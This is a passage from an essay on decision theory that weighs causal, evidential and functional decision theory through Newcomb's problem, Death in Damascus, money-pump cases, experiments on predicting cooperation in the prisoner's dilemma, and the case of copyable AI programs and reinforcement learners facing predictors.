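In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020), Ahmed responds that Wells's example could describe any of four decision problems, and that followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in all four. As Weatherson explains the reply, comparing Eva and Casey is unfair because their situations at stage one are not equivalent. Eva knows that she will use EDT later and Casey knows that she will use CDT, so they have different evidence about what will happen if they look.

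This is partly right. Given what Eva will do if she looks, her options at stage one are to lose $1,000 on average or to lose $2,000, and she takes the better one. Weatherson notes that a causalist who expected to become an evidentialist before stage two would also pay the fee. CDT permits everything Eva actually does, since once she has paid the fee she takes the box for free. Her trouble comes from the choice she would have made if she had seen the light.

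Ahmed's standard, which compares only people with the same information, supports that choice too. Among people who see that the light is on, those who pay for the box get $3,000 and the others average $2,667. Among people who see that it is off, those who pay lose less than those who don't.

But Weatherson points out that evidentialists and causalists also have different beliefs in Newcomb's problem, where the causalist thinks the opaque box is empty and the evidentialist thinks it is full. If such differences make a comparison unfair, the taunt fails in the case it was made for. Ahmed could reply that the difference in Newcomb's problem comes from the choice people are making now, whereas in Wells's game it comes from a choice they will make later. That would save the taunt, but he would have to treat Eva's future use of EDT as a circumstance, like her eye colour, while giving her credit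 for using EDT now.

So Ahmed's reply succeeds only in part. It shows that Eva does as well as she can at each point, given what she expects to do later. But someone who follows EDT throughout still foreseeably ends up $2,000 behind someone who follows CDT throughout, when the same coin decides what both of them find. Weatherson's game with the coin and the demon avoids Ahmed's complaint, because everyone in it has the same beliefs once the coin has landed tails.

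### Death in Damascus

Ahmed also claims that causalists end up worse off than evidentialists in one case where both have the same opportunities. Many of the cases used against CDT derive from a story that Gibbard and Harper brought into decision theory in 1978. A man in Damascus can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death has predicted which city he will be in and is waiting for him there.

The man cannot settle on either city. The Alignment Forum's article *Death in Damascus* explains that if he sees himself deciding to stay, he concludes that staying will be fatal and he would be safe in Aleppo. If he sees himself deciding to flee, he concludes the opposite. Philosophers call this decision instability. CDT tells him to choose the city where he thinks Death is less likely to be, but as soon as he chooses it, he thinks Death will be there.

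In the original story, the man will die whatever he does, so no theory does better than another. *Dicing with Death* (Ahmed, 2014) gives him another option. For a small fee, he can let a coin toss choose which city he goes to, and Death can't predict how the coin will land. Tossing it raises his chance of survival from about zero to one half.

In a blog post also called *Dicing with death*, Schwarz gives survival a value of 10 and death a value of 0, and calls the cost of the fee d. Let q be the man's probability that Death is in Aleppo. Then CDT assigns these values:

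Stay in Damascus: 10 × q

Flee to Aleppo: 10 × (1 − q)

Toss the coin: 5 − d

If q is at least one half, staying is worth at least 5. If it is less, fleeing is worth more than 5. One of the cities therefore always looks better than paying for the coin, so CDT never recommends paying, however small the fee. Under EDT, both cities are worth about 0, because going to either one is evidence that Death is there, so EDT recommends the coin. FDT also recommends it, because Death has foreseen whichever city the man's procedure selects. Soares and Levinstein (2017) claim in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that FDT escapes the counterexamples to both older theories.

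The causalist cannot blame the man's lack of opportunities here, because anyone can buy the coin toss and it would work equally well for a causalist and an evidentialist.

Schwarz replies that the argument against CDT stops the man's reasoning too early. If he begins to lean towards Damascus, he should become more confident that Death is there, and that makes Aleppo look better. Brian Skyrms and James Joyce developed versions of CDT in which an agent takes this kind of evidence into account and keeps revising his beliefs until they settle. The man's beliefs seem to settle only when he is exactly undecided between the two cities, and some process other than reasoning must then break the tie. Whether he survives depends on whether Death can predict that process. Schwarz works out the average results:

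| What Death can predict | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor how the tie breaks | 5 | 5 − d |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only how the tie breaks | 0 | 5 − d |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

CDT does better than EDT in the first two rows. But Ahmed's example is in the third row, and CDT's results in the other rows don't help a causalist who faces that case.

Schwarz goes on to argue that CDT does not recommend indecision in Ahmed's case after all, and that no choice or state of indecision is stable once the man reasons about it. If he is undecided and Death can foresee how the tie will break, he should expect to die, so every definite choice looks better than remaining undecided. If he is certain that he will toss the coin, he thinks each city is equally likely to be safe, so he could go to Aleppo and save the fee.

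Schwarz finds this "a little awkward" but not absurd. He imagines that the fee is the loss of both arms. A man who was sure he was going to toss the coin would then see a much less harmful way to get the same 50% chance. Decision theory may have no answer in such a case, or it may need an extra rule for when nothing is stable. Schwarz suggests the rule could rank the states the man might settle into by how well he should expect to do in each. Deciding to toss the coin would then rank highest.

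That rule gives the answer most people want, but it borrows from EDT the idea of valuing a choice by what the agent should expect once he has made it. A causalist can still adopt it without giving up two-boxing, because taking both boxes is stable in Newcomb's problem and so the extra rule never applies there.

### Paying a dollar for an empty box

Instability can also cost money. The LessWrong text of *Death in Damascus* adds a $1 ticket that pays $11 if the man survives. He must buy or refuse it as he chooses a city. A causalist who doesn't revise his beliefs while choosing thinks he has at least an even chance of surviving, so he buys the ticket. Once he has chosen, he expects to die, so he thinks the ticket is worthless and will sell it back for a cent, losing 99 cents.

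*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) uses a simpler offer. A seller has two boxes priced at $1 each, and the buyer can buy one or neither. Yesterday, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both the buyer and the seller think her prediction is 75% likely to be correct.

Whichever box he buys, it has a 25% chance of containing $3, so after paying $1 he loses $0.25 on average (0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25). Under EDT he would buy nothing, and the same is true under FDT, since the seller is modelling his reasoning.

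To see what CDT recommends, let p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that the seller predicted he would buy box 1 or box 2, and let p₀ be his probability that she predicted he would buy neither. These add up to 1. Box 1 contains money unless she predicted he would buy it, so its probability of containing money is p₀ + p₂. For box 2 it is p₀ + p₁. Together these come to

(p₀ + p₂) + (p₀ + p₁) = 1 + p₀

which is at least 1. At least one of the boxes must therefore have a probability of one half or more of containing $3. CDT values that box at 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 or more, and tells him to buy it. He expects to gain at least 50 cents from a purchase that loses 25 cents on average. As soon as he has paid, he agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

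The seller can profit with much lower accuracy than this. Suppose she is right about which box he will buy only 55% of the time, and she puts $2.10 in the box she predicts he won't buy. He still expects to gain at least 5 cents, while she makes $1 − 0.45 × $2.10, or about 5.5 cents, per sale on average. The example doesn't show that anyone could predict buyers even this well.

Joyce's Rachel could say that the million was never available to her, but this buyer could have kept his dollar. Oesterheld and Conitzer think this makes their case stronger than Newcomb's problem, because the causalist takes the loss voluntarily. The opportunities are still not equal in every respect. If the seller correctly predicts that an evidentialist will buy nothing, both boxes are full, and the evidentialist passes up a gain of $2. A causalist who buys usually faces one full box and one empty box. A causalist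 can therefore say that evidentialists get the better offers here as well, but that does not explain why he should hand over a dollar he could have kept.

Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn the average loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel Tuesday's offer if the buyer pays her 20 cents. He knows he will follow CDT on Tuesday and buy a box, and on Monday he treats that purchase like any other future event. He expects to lose 25 cents on it, so he pays the 20 cents. He could have kept all his money by refusing both offers. Philosophers call a set of deals that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

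As in Wells's game, the buyer pays now to stop himself from doing something worse later. He would pay on Monday even if he followed EDT that day, so long as he expected to follow CDT on Tuesday. One difference favours EDT. Eva changes her mind after she sees the light, but nothing happens between Monday and Tuesday to change the buyer's evidence or what he can affect. Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that he changes his mind only because CDT treats a present choice differently from a future one. Eva's excuse is fairly weak, though, since she would have changed her mind whatever the light showed.

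Ahmed's *Frustration and Delay* uses the same difference between present and future choices. An agent can take box A now, take box B now, or accept a free $1,000 and choose between the boxes in five minutes. A brain scan has already predicted which box she will end up taking. That box is empty, and the other contains $1,000,000. According to CDT, she has at least an even chance of finding the million if she chooses now, but if she waits, she expects to end up with the empty box. So she turns down the $1,000, gets the empty box anyway, and ends up with $1,000 less than if she had waited.

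### What causalists say about the money

Schwarz replies to Oesterheld and Conitzer in a blog post, *More troublesome sequential choices*. He denies that the buyer should rely on the beliefs he had before he started deliberating. He argues that an option should have the highest expected value at the moment of choice. Neither box does, because once the buyer has settled on one, the other looks better. Declining doesn't either, since it is evidence that both boxes are full.

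According to Schwarz, the buyer should remain undecided between the boxes. If the seller can't foresee how his indecision will end, he has an even chance of buying the full box and makes 50 cents on average, while the evidentialist makes nothing. If she can foresee it, no choice is stable. Even then, Schwarz thinks that declining is intuitively better than buying, and that someone who expected to buy a box "stupidly" on Tuesday would be right to pay the 20 cents on Monday.

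Oesterheld and Conitzer had anticipated an appeal to randomness. The seller could leave both boxes empty if she predicted that the buyer would choose at random, or she could remove the money if she saw him toss a coin. They also suggest a different repair. The buyer could consider several sets of probabilities instead of one, including some on which box 1 is probably empty and some on which box 2 is, and judge each purchase by the set that gives it the lowest expected value. He would then buy nothing but would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

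Another causalist response comes from Solomon, who argues in *Risk averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated* that risk aversion protects causalists in the Frustrater, a case closely related to this offer. Solomon regards the right response to pure instability as an open problem.

These replies defend CDT by abandoning the simple version that Oesterheld and Conitzer attack. That is a real concession, but every version still recommends two-boxing. If the revised theories give no recommendation when the seller can foresee everything, they never tell the buyer to lose money, but they also leave him without guidance on a choice he still has to make.

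Schwarz is more troubled by a case from Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle* (2021). An agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and can then pay $60 to swap it for the next one in the cycle, with A following C. A reliable predictor has already put nothing in the box he expects her to end up with, $100 in the one after it, and a $100 debt in the one before it. Suppose she has taken A. If he expected her to keep it, A is worth $0 and B is worth $100. If he expected her to swap, A is worth −$100 and B is worth $0. In both cases, B is worth $100 more than A, so according to CDT she should pay $60 to swap. She ends up with an empty box and loses $60, while an evidentialist keeps her first box and breaks even.

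According to Schwarz, the case is closer to Newcomb's problem than it looks. Causalists and evidentialists have the same choice of boxes at the start, but whichever box a causalist takes will probably contain a debt, because the predictor knew that she would swap it. She loses $60, but she would have lost $100 if she had kept the box. Whether she did well depends on whether we should judge her by the $60 she lost or the $100 she would have lost.

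### Wealth created by a choice

Chloe, the two-boxer in Gallow's dialogue, compared one-boxing and two-boxing against the same run of boxes. Her method fails in a game with two doors, where a predictor who is right 80% of the time puts $100 behind whichever door he thinks the player won't open. Someone who always opens the black door averages $20, but would have averaged $80 by opening the white door against the same run. Someone who always opens the white door would likewise have done better with the black one, so by her method, whichever door a player always opens is the worse choice.

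Chloe then tries the deliberation account that Skyrms and Joyce defended. It tells her to be equally likely to open either door, which would earn her an average of $50 if nobody could predict her choice. Erica, the one-boxer, points out that the predictor can predict it, so Chloe will average only $20.

Another game shows the problem with ignoring this. Envelope Y always contains $20. Envelope X contains $100 if the predictor expected Chloe to take Y, and nothing if he expected her to take X. He is right 90% of the time. Chloe's deliberation settles when she is seven-eighths likely to take X, which earns her $11.25 on average. She could have earned $20 every time by taking Y. She can say that she did as well as possible only if she pretends that nobody can predict her, and that means giving up the proposal. In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) also objects that some defences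 of CDT in unstable cases calculate expected utility incorrectly, though he tentatively defends Joyce's version.

Chloe finally stops looking for a single run of games in which to compare people. She lets each person face the run that goes with her own choice, and asks how much more she would have made by choosing differently. For a choice between two options, A and B, the average loss from choosing A is

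Loss(A) = Σ P(K | A) × [U(K and B) − U(K and A)]

where the Ks are Lewis's hypotheses about what depends on her act. The probabilities take her choice into account, as they do in EDT. The difference in brackets is causal, because it holds the situation fixed and changes only the act. A negative loss means that her choice created wealth. Gallow's revised theory says that choosing A is irrational if B has a smaller loss. It gives these results:

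| Choice | Average winnings | What the other option would have paid | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem (90% accuracy): one box | $900,000 | $901,000 | $1,000 |
| Newcomb's problem (90% accuracy): both boxes | $101,000 | $100,000 | −$1,000 |
| Either door | $20 | $80 | $60 |
| Envelope X | $10 | $20 | $10 |
| Envelope Y | $20 | $90 | $70 |

Two-boxing wins, and either door is permissible because both lose the same amount. Chloe accepts a loss that nobody could avoid and objects only to losing more than necessary.

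Erica asks why they shouldn't just measure how much richer each of them became. Chloe imagines that the predictor pays the million into the player's bank account the day before the player chooses. A one-boxer's fortune would then stay the same when she refused the thousand, and a two-boxer's would rise by $1,000. The timing of the payment should make no difference, so Chloe compares what people have with what they would have had if they had chosen differently. Similarly, we judge an heir's investments by what he did with the money, not by how much he inherited.

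This lets causalists connect rationality with riches, but it is no more neutral than Chloe's first comparison, because her formula still holds each situation fixed.

The envelope game is also a problem for Chloe. Her theory requires her to take X, so she averages $10, although she and Erica could both have had $20 for certain. She accepts this, and says that people can end up poor because they are rational. But then she can't rely on total winnings when they favour her side, as they do in Wells's game. By Chloe's measure, both of the choices Eva actually makes in that game create wealth. Paying the fee saves Eva $1,000 on average compared with looking, and taking the box for free saves her another $3,000.

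## Are problems with mind readers too artificial to count?

Newcomb's predictor, the seller with her two boxes and Death in Damascus all foresee what someone will choose. Most people will never deal with anyone like that. Instead of arguing about opportunities, a causalist can therefore reject these cases as tests and say that we should judge a decision theory by how well it serves people in the situations they actually meet.

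Philosophers have long been impatient with the problem. Slezak (1998), in *Rational Decision Theory*, quotes Richard Jeffrey calling it "a prisoners' dilemma for space cadets", a science-fiction successor to the old puzzles about predestination. Jeffrey himself built the framework behind EDT, in which the probability of a state can depend on the act.

Slezak thinks the problem is worse than science fiction. The agent has to work out what the predictor expects, but that depends on her own reasoning, so she is really trying to outguess herself. Slezak compares this to the sentence "This sentence is false", which is true if it is false and false if it is true. He describes a variant that makes the similarity clearer, in which the predictor puts a million in whichever of two boxes he expects her to leave, so as soon as she settles on one box, she has a reason to prefer the other.

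That is a fair description of the variant, which has the same structure as Death in Damascus. But the original problem doesn't have this circularity. An agent who follows CDT takes both boxes whether or not she expects to find a million, and an agent who follows EDT takes one. We could also set up the original problem today for a simple computer program, by running the program once, filling the box according to its answer, and running it again on the same inputs. The problem is therefore possible, and the complaint can only be that it is remote from life.

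### Three ways to predict a choice

jaek (2019), in *Thoughts from a Two Boxer*, a blog post, turns the complaint into an argument. Everything we know about how other people will behave comes from watching people in general, watching the person concerned, hearing what she says she intends, and knowing ourselves. Nobody today has to make a decision while someone else runs an accurate simulation of her. The usual story leaves out how the predictor does his job, and jaek thinks this detail matters. He might do it in any of these ways:

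- He understands the agent's inner workings well enough to simulate her.
- He has seen many agents like her face problems like this one. He works out how likely she is to take one box, and fills it if the probability is high enough.
- He has followed her own past behaviour and extrapolates from it.

Only simulation seems unfair to jaek. The other methods of prediction leave an agent with ordinary causal reasons to take one box. If the predictor relies on her record and she expects to meet many predictors, then one-boxing today builds a record that will earn her full boxes later. If he relies on how people like her choose, then one-boxing improves her group's statistics, and she should do it if she cares more about the money the others will gain than about the small sum she gives up. So CDT does worse only against a predictor who simulates the agent, and no such predictor exists.

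This works well for repeated dealings. Suppose an agent plays ten games with a predictor who fills the opaque box whenever the agent took one box in the previous game, and the box starts full. If the agent follows CDT, she takes one box in each of the first nine games, giving up $1,000 each time because a million in the next game depends on it. In the tenth game she takes both boxes, which brings her total to $10,001,000. Someone who one-boxes out of habit gets $10,000,000. EDT and FDT would also recommend taking both boxes in the tenth game, because she knows that the box is full and that this predictor looks only at her previous move.

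A one-off choice is like the tenth game, though, since no later predictor will hear about it. Suppose the predictor has noticed how people behave in their last game, and leaves the last box empty for players he expects to take both. A follower of CDT has no reputation to protect in that game, so she takes both boxes and gets $1,000. The same can then happen in the ninth game. If the last box will be empty whatever she does in the ninth game, she has no reason to one-box then either, and a predictor who foresees this will leave that game's box empty too.

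Concern for the group doesn't give CDT a reason to take only one box either. A single choice doesn't affect the group's statistics if nobody records it. Even if someone does, jaek's reason applies only to an agent who wants the others to have money, and the agent in Newcomb's problem wants it for herself. So in a one-off choice, CDT recommends taking both boxes against the two realistic predictors, just as it does against a simulator. If the predictor is any good, the agent will find the opaque box empty.

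One point still counts in jaek's favour. Suppose the agent knows her own record and knows that the predictor used nothing else. She then learns nothing more about his prediction from her choice, so EDT also recommends taking both boxes. This is the tickle defence again, with a record in place of a desire. EDT recommends one-boxing only if the prediction reflects something about her that she hasn't already taken into account. A realistic predictor can therefore have a high success rate without CDT and EDT disagreeing about what to do.

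### Doubting the story

jaek would still take both boxes if someone announced a real Newcomb experiment, but only because jaek wouldn't believe that anyone had an accurate predictor to use. Lewis had a different reason. He would have taken both boxes while fully believing in the predictor.

By evidential standards, doubting the predictor supports two-boxing only if the doubt is nearly total. Suppose an agent gives probability m to the predictor being genuine and right 99% of the time, and otherwise thinks the contents are unrelated to her choice. Taking one box raises the probability that it is full by 0.98 × m, which is worth $980,000 × m to her, and costs her $1,000. One-boxing therefore has the higher expected value once m exceeds about one in 980.

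Even a causalist could also take one box if they doubted that their choice had no influence on the contents. In *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, Schmidtz and Wright say they would take both boxes if they knew their choice had no such influence, but only the opaque one if they couldn't rule it out. People normally treat a strong correlation between an act and a result as a sign that the act helps cause the result, and they are usually right.

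Their predictor is right 90% of the time. Let c be the agent's probability that her choice really does affect what is in the box. If it does, one-boxing is better by $900,000 − $101,000 = $799,000. If it doesn't, two-boxing is better by $1,000. CDT therefore recommends one-boxing when

c × $799,000 > (1 − c) × $1,000

and so when c is greater than 1/800. A careful causalist who saw a long line of rich one-boxers, and had no idea how the trick worked, might well join them.

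So part of what makes Newcomb's problem artificial is the agent's certainty that her choice makes no difference to what is in the box, in addition to the predictor's accuracy. Few people are that sure of how their world works. CDT's followers would therefore lose less in a realistic version than in the thought experiment. This doesn't change CDT's advice to someone who does have that certainty.

### Does CDT win in ordinary life?

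If we set aside every case that involves a predictor or a copy, we still need to ask which rival theories CDT outperforms in the remaining cases before we favor it as the theory that works in the real world.

CDT only ties with FDT in ordinary situations, where nobody has modelled the agent's decision procedure and nobody else is using it. The procedure's output then makes a difference only through what the agent does. Changing the output therefore changes exactly what changing the act would change, so both formulas assign the same expected utility to every option. For the student deciding whether to study, both theories give the values 0.1 and −0.6.

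It also ties with EDT in most of them, because an act is usually evidence of a result only if it tends to produce that result. The two theories differ when the act and the result have a hidden common cause. Schmidtz and Wright retell an example of Nozick's. Joe knows that his father is either Stu or Tom. Stu died of an inheritable disease that is genetically linked to a taste for academic life, and Tom did not. Joe would like to be an academic, but he reasons that choosing athletics would make it less likely that he is Stu's son. Nozick thought it would be wild to choose a career on that basis, since Joe can do nothing about who his father is.

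CDT does better than EDT here, even by the plain averages that one-boxers like to use. Imagine many people in Joe's position, half following CDT and half following EDT. As long as the gene doesn't influence which theory they follow, the disease is equally common in both halves, but the people who follow EDT have careers they like less.

But the tickle defence applies here too. If the gene works by giving people a taste for academic life, and Joe can tell whether he has that taste, EDT lets him become an academic. The causalist needs a case in which the correlation remains even given everything Joe can learn by introspection, and it is hard to say how often such cases occur.

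Smoking doesn't clearly favor CDT either. Schmidtz and Wright's "Fisher smoking hypothesis" is a version of the smoking lesion in which a defective gene causes both smoking and cancer. But a real smoker doesn't know that this hypothesis is true. While she is unsure whether smoking causes cancer, the risk that it does is a good reason to abstain, so CDT and EDT agree again.

A causalist who dismisses Newcomb's problem as artificial must also dismiss the other cases in which causalists do better than evidentialists. Wells's game with the coin and the light depends on a reliable predictor, and so does Weatherson's game with the demon.

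CDT's remaining advantage is mostly practical convenience. It needs only a map of causes and effects, which the sciences already help us draw, whereas FDT needs a map of what depends on a procedure's output, and how to draw that map is an unsolved problem. Using CDT is a sensible way to save effort wherever both theories give the same answer. But this convenience doesn't make anyone richer, and a tie in ordinary life doesn't make up for a loss elsewhere. How much a loss in rare situations should count is a separate question.

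### How well do people read each other?

Situations with mind readers may not be so rare. Adele Lopez replied to jaek that people constantly make decisions based on accurate models of other people, and that Newcomb's problem is only the limiting case. With Newcomb's payoffs, the theories disagree even if the predictor is barely better than a coin flip. Lopez mentions the Aaronson oracle, a program that guesses which of two keys a person will press next. It tracks what the person has tended to press after similar sequences, without simulating anybody, and most people fall into patterns even when they try to press keys at random.

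Another commenter, romeostevensit, added that people are "quite leaky" and that evolution probably favoured this. Psychologists have tested something close to this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

Frank, Gilovich and Regan ran the best-known experiment in 1993, and Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) describe its design in *We can see inside*. Ninety-nine strangers talked in groups of three for 30 minutes, knowing that they would then play the game with both other members of their group. Mutual cooperation paid each player $2 and mutual defection paid each $1. If only one player defected, the defector got $3 and the cooperator got nothing. Each player predicted what the other two would do, which produced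 198 predictions. The predictions were better than chance, even though anyone who planned to defect had a reason to seem trustworthy during the conversation.

Sparks and colleagues ran three similar studies and combined them with the original and two earlier replications, for a total of 1,368 predictions. They measured accuracy with an odds ratio, which is the odds that a player predicted cooperation when her partner went on to cooperate, divided by the same odds when her partner went on to defect. A ratio of 1 means that the predictions were no better than chance. The combined ratio was 2.19, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.34 to 3.57. Results varied a good deal between studies. One of the new studies found no ability to predict (0.90), while another gave a ratio of 4.0. Partners always believed players who announced that they would defect, and the analysis left those players out.

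The measure that matters for Newcomb's problem is the average of a predictor's accuracy on cooperators and his accuracy on defectors. The combined ratio of 2.19 corresponds to an average of at most 60%. The average is a little lower when predictors lean towards one answer, as these players did towards cooperation.

Even this modest ability may depend on talking about the game. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, had 105 students chat in groups of three for ten minutes without telling them that a prisoner's dilemma would follow. The students cooperated in about two-thirds of their decisions, but they could not tell who would cooperate with them. Other participants who watched videos of the conversations did little better. In the earlier experiments, players could promise to cooperate and judge whether each other's promises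 were sincere. Manson and colleagues regard that as detecting liars, which is a different task from detecting defectors.

So strangers can read each other slightly, in some conditions. Whether that is enough depends on the stakes. None of these experiments was a Newcomb problem, because players did not have to cooperate with people who they thought would cooperate. Suppose that they had always done so, and defected otherwise. With Frank, Gilovich and Regan's payoffs and a partner who is right 60% of the time, the averages are:

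Cooperate: 0.6 × $2 + 0.4 × $0 = $1.20

Defect: 0.4 × $3 + 0.6 × $1 = $1.80

Even EDT recommends defecting. The partner would have to be right more than 75% of the time before cooperating had the higher average.

A weak predictor is enough in Newcomb's problem because a million dollars is a thousand times what the agent gives up by one-boxing. In the laboratory game, a partner's cooperation is worth only twice what the agent gives up by cooperating. A partner who is right 60% of the time is accurate enough if what she controls is worth more than five times what the agent would gain by cheating her. That may well be true of a job, a business partnership or a marriage, and the people involved usually know each other much better than strangers do after half an hour. But they also tend to deal with each other repeatedly, so CDT already gives them reasons to behave well.

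### Changing what the agent wants

Schwarz accepts that situations structured like these puzzles "arguably come up a lot" and came up often in our evolutionary past. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, his published referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, he proposes handling them by changing the agent's preferences, not her decision theory.

One of his examples is a prisoner's dilemma between a woman called Twinky and her clone. If both confess, each spends five years in prison. If both stay silent, each spends one. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. A selfish Twinky who follows CDT confesses, and so does her clone. Now suppose that she cares as much about her clone's sentence as about her own. She will then look at the total number of years:

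| | Clone stays silent | Clone confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Twinky stays silent | 1 + 1 = 2 | 10 + 0 = 10 |
| Twinky confesses | 0 + 10 = 10 | 5 + 5 = 10 |

Silence is now better if the clone stays silent and no worse if she confesses, so CDT recommends it. Both women spend one year in prison.

Pride can likewise help a follower of CDT in a case of blackmail. Stormy knows about something Donald has done and considers asking him for hush money. If he refuses and exposes her, both of them suffer. If Donald only wants to limit the damage, he will pay, and Stormy will blackmail him because she knows that. But if he would rather bring her down with him than give in, he will follow CDT and refuse, so Stormy has no reason to try. Schwarz says that if he were designing a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build a follower of CDT who cares what happens to others. This agent would still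 take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks that this kind of situation "practically never arises".

The proposal shows that good results in these cases are not evidence for FDT in particular, since an agent can get them another way. It also describes people quite well. Many of us refuse to give in to threats because we are angry, not because we have thought about what our decision procedure outputs.

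This defence of CDT's performance has a weakness, though. A decision theory is supposed to tell an agent how to get what she already wants, and a selfish prisoner doesn't learn that by being told she would spend less time in prison if she were unselfish. Schwarz accepts that, in a world like ours, purely selfish agents might do better over their lifetimes if they followed FDT, but he doesn't think this makes FDT's advice correct.

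Changing an agent's preferences is also less precise than changing her decision theory. CDT permits a Twinky who cares equally about everyone to stay silent even with a partner who is nothing like her and is certain to confess, because the total is ten years either way. But staying silent doubles her own sentence from five years to ten. An agent who follows FDT stays silent only if her partner's choice depends on the same reasoning as hers. Caring about others, however, works without any theory of which decision procedures match.

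### Should a theory survive odd cases?

The commenter justinpombrio answered jaek differently, with an analogy from algebra. Using the standard formula for cubic equations sometimes requires imaginary numbers, even to find a real solution. For example, the formula gives the solution x = 4 to x³ = 15x + 4 only by way of the square root of −121. The imaginary parts cancel at the end, but a mathematician who refused to write them down would get stuck. Similarly, it might be easier to find the right theory for a world without mind readers by first finding one that can cope with them.

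This is a good reason to study strange cases, but it doesn't show that a bad result in one of them refutes a theory. Newton's mechanics gives wrong answers for objects moving close to the speed of light, but engineers sensibly still use it for bridges. A causalist could likewise treat CDT as a rule that works within certain limits.

Most causalists don't want to defend CDT by saying that predictors are rare. Lewis, for example, did not exclude Newcomb's problem from the scope of his theory. If CDT explains what makes any choice rational, it has to be right about unlikely choices as well as likely ones, so any mistake it makes about predictors counts against it. If CDT is only a useful rule, the rarity of predictors is a strong defense, but then FDT or EDT could be the true theory that explains why the rule usually works.

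Artificiality may still weaken the case against CDT in another way. We learned to judge choices in a world where people who prosper after doing something have usually prospered *because* they did it. If one-boxing appeals to us because of that habit, its appeal is poor evidence that it is rational in a case where the choice doesn't cause the money to be there. One-boxers get more on average whatever our intuitions are, but the claim that this shows who was rational depends on those intuitions.

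Vaniver, replying to jaek, says that if someone assumes mind reading is impossible and turns out to be wrong, a real mind reader can exploit her indefinitely. If she leaves a small probability for bizarre events, she can learn from her losses and stop them. Vaniver also accepts that it is worth doing badly in worlds that don't exist in order to do better in worlds that do. Neither remark quite fits CDT. Its followers can learn that a predictor is genuine and still take both boxes, so learning alone doesn't stop their losses. And since CDT only ties with FDT when there are no predictors, it isn't clear what they gain in exchange for doing worse when there are.

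### Programs that others can copy or read

jaek's argument begins from the fact that nobody can simulate a human being accurately. At the end of the post, jaek notices that this is not true of software. An artificial agent would probably be a program on somebody's computer, and it could reason that its makers can see all of its workings, or hold copies that they use for predictions. Having written this, jaek suddenly understood why people who work on AI take such problems seriously, and wondered whether the post still had a purpose.

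As in the reply to Slezak, anyone who has a program and knows what inputs it will receive can run a copy of it in advance. If the program uses no random numbers, the copy will give the same output as the original. The predictor doesn't need to understand why the program chooses as it does. Prediction gets harder if he has to guess the inputs, or if the program uses a source of randomness that he can't reproduce.

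In 2019, Vaniver expected that agents would fairly soon reason about one another with access to source code, even if the only ones doing so were human operators deciding whether to run a program. The commenter cousin_it pointed out that simulations, amnesia and copies of one AI trying to cooperate all lead to much the same theory as Newcomb's problem. jaek's complaint about mind reading doesn't apply to agents like these.

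Such a program may not learn to take one box. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors, Oesterheld and colleagues (2021) studied programs that learn from experience how much reward each action tends to bring and come to favour the action with the highest estimate. They proved that such a program can settle only on a policy whose actions are the best available when the environment already expects that policy.

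One-boxing fails this test if the predictor knows only the learner's general policy. Suppose the learner nearly always takes one box, so the opaque box is nearly always full. To keep learning, it still has to try taking both from time to time. When it does, it gets $1,001,000, because the predictor did not foresee that particular experiment. Its estimate of the payoff from taking both boxes rises above its estimate for taking one, and it switches. The predictor then stops filling the box. The learner never settles on the policy that would have earned it the most, even though nobody programmed it to follow CDT.

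The result would be different if the predictor foresaw every individual choice, including the learner's experiments. The opaque box would then nearly always be empty when the learner took both boxes, so the same learner would come to prefer taking only the opaque box.

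## Can any decision theory win in every conceivable world?

No decision theory can win in every conceivable world, if winning means doing at least as well as every rival. For any theory and a rival that disagrees with it, we can describe a world where a mind reader penalizes only agents who follow the first theory.

Suppose two theories disagree about some problem P, with the first recommending act A and the second recommending act B. Imagine a world in which nobody ever faces P, but a mind reader works out what each person would do if they faced it. He gives $1,000,000 to everyone he expects would choose A, and nothing to anyone else. Followers of the first theory get rich in that world, but followers of the second get rich in a world where he pays those he expects would choose B instead. So for any two theories that ever disagree, each loses to the other in some conceivable world.

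The mind reader only has to be right more than half the time for the people he rewards to do better on average. If he is right with probability q, those who would make the choice he rewards get q × $1,000,000 on average, and the others get (1 − q) × $1,000,000. The difference is (2q − 1) × $1,000,000, or $20,000 when he is right 51% of the time.

Even a bad decision theory can win in some worlds. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that choosing by alphabetical order, as Yudkowsky's superbeing wanted, does very well where a reliable predictor rewards exactly the people who do it.

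They accept that the same goes for FDT. They describe a mind reader who gives $1,000,000 to people she thinks would two-box in Newcomb's problem, and another who gives it to people she thinks follow EDT. They write that every theory is vulnerable to such cases and that "dominance of that form is impossible", meaning that no theory outperforms all the others in all settings. They therefore limit their claim for FDT to problems they consider fair.

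### Two predictors who are right 99% of the time

Let's compare the mind reader who favours two-boxers with Newcomb's predictor, and assume both are right 99% of the time. The mind reader gives each person a closed box. It contains $1,000,000 if he expects she would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and nothing otherwise.

| | One-boxer's average | Two-boxer's average | One-boxer's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
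| Newcomb's predictor | $990,000 | $11,000 | $979,000 |
| Reversed predictor | $10,000 | $990,000 | −$980,000 |

The leads differ by $1,000 because the one-boxer gives up $1,000 in Newcomb's problem, whereas nobody has to give up anything with the reversed predictor.

Who is richer overall depends on which predictor people meet more often. Let f be the share of these encounters that are with Newcomb's predictor. One-boxers come out ahead when

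f × $979,000 > (1 − f) × $980,000

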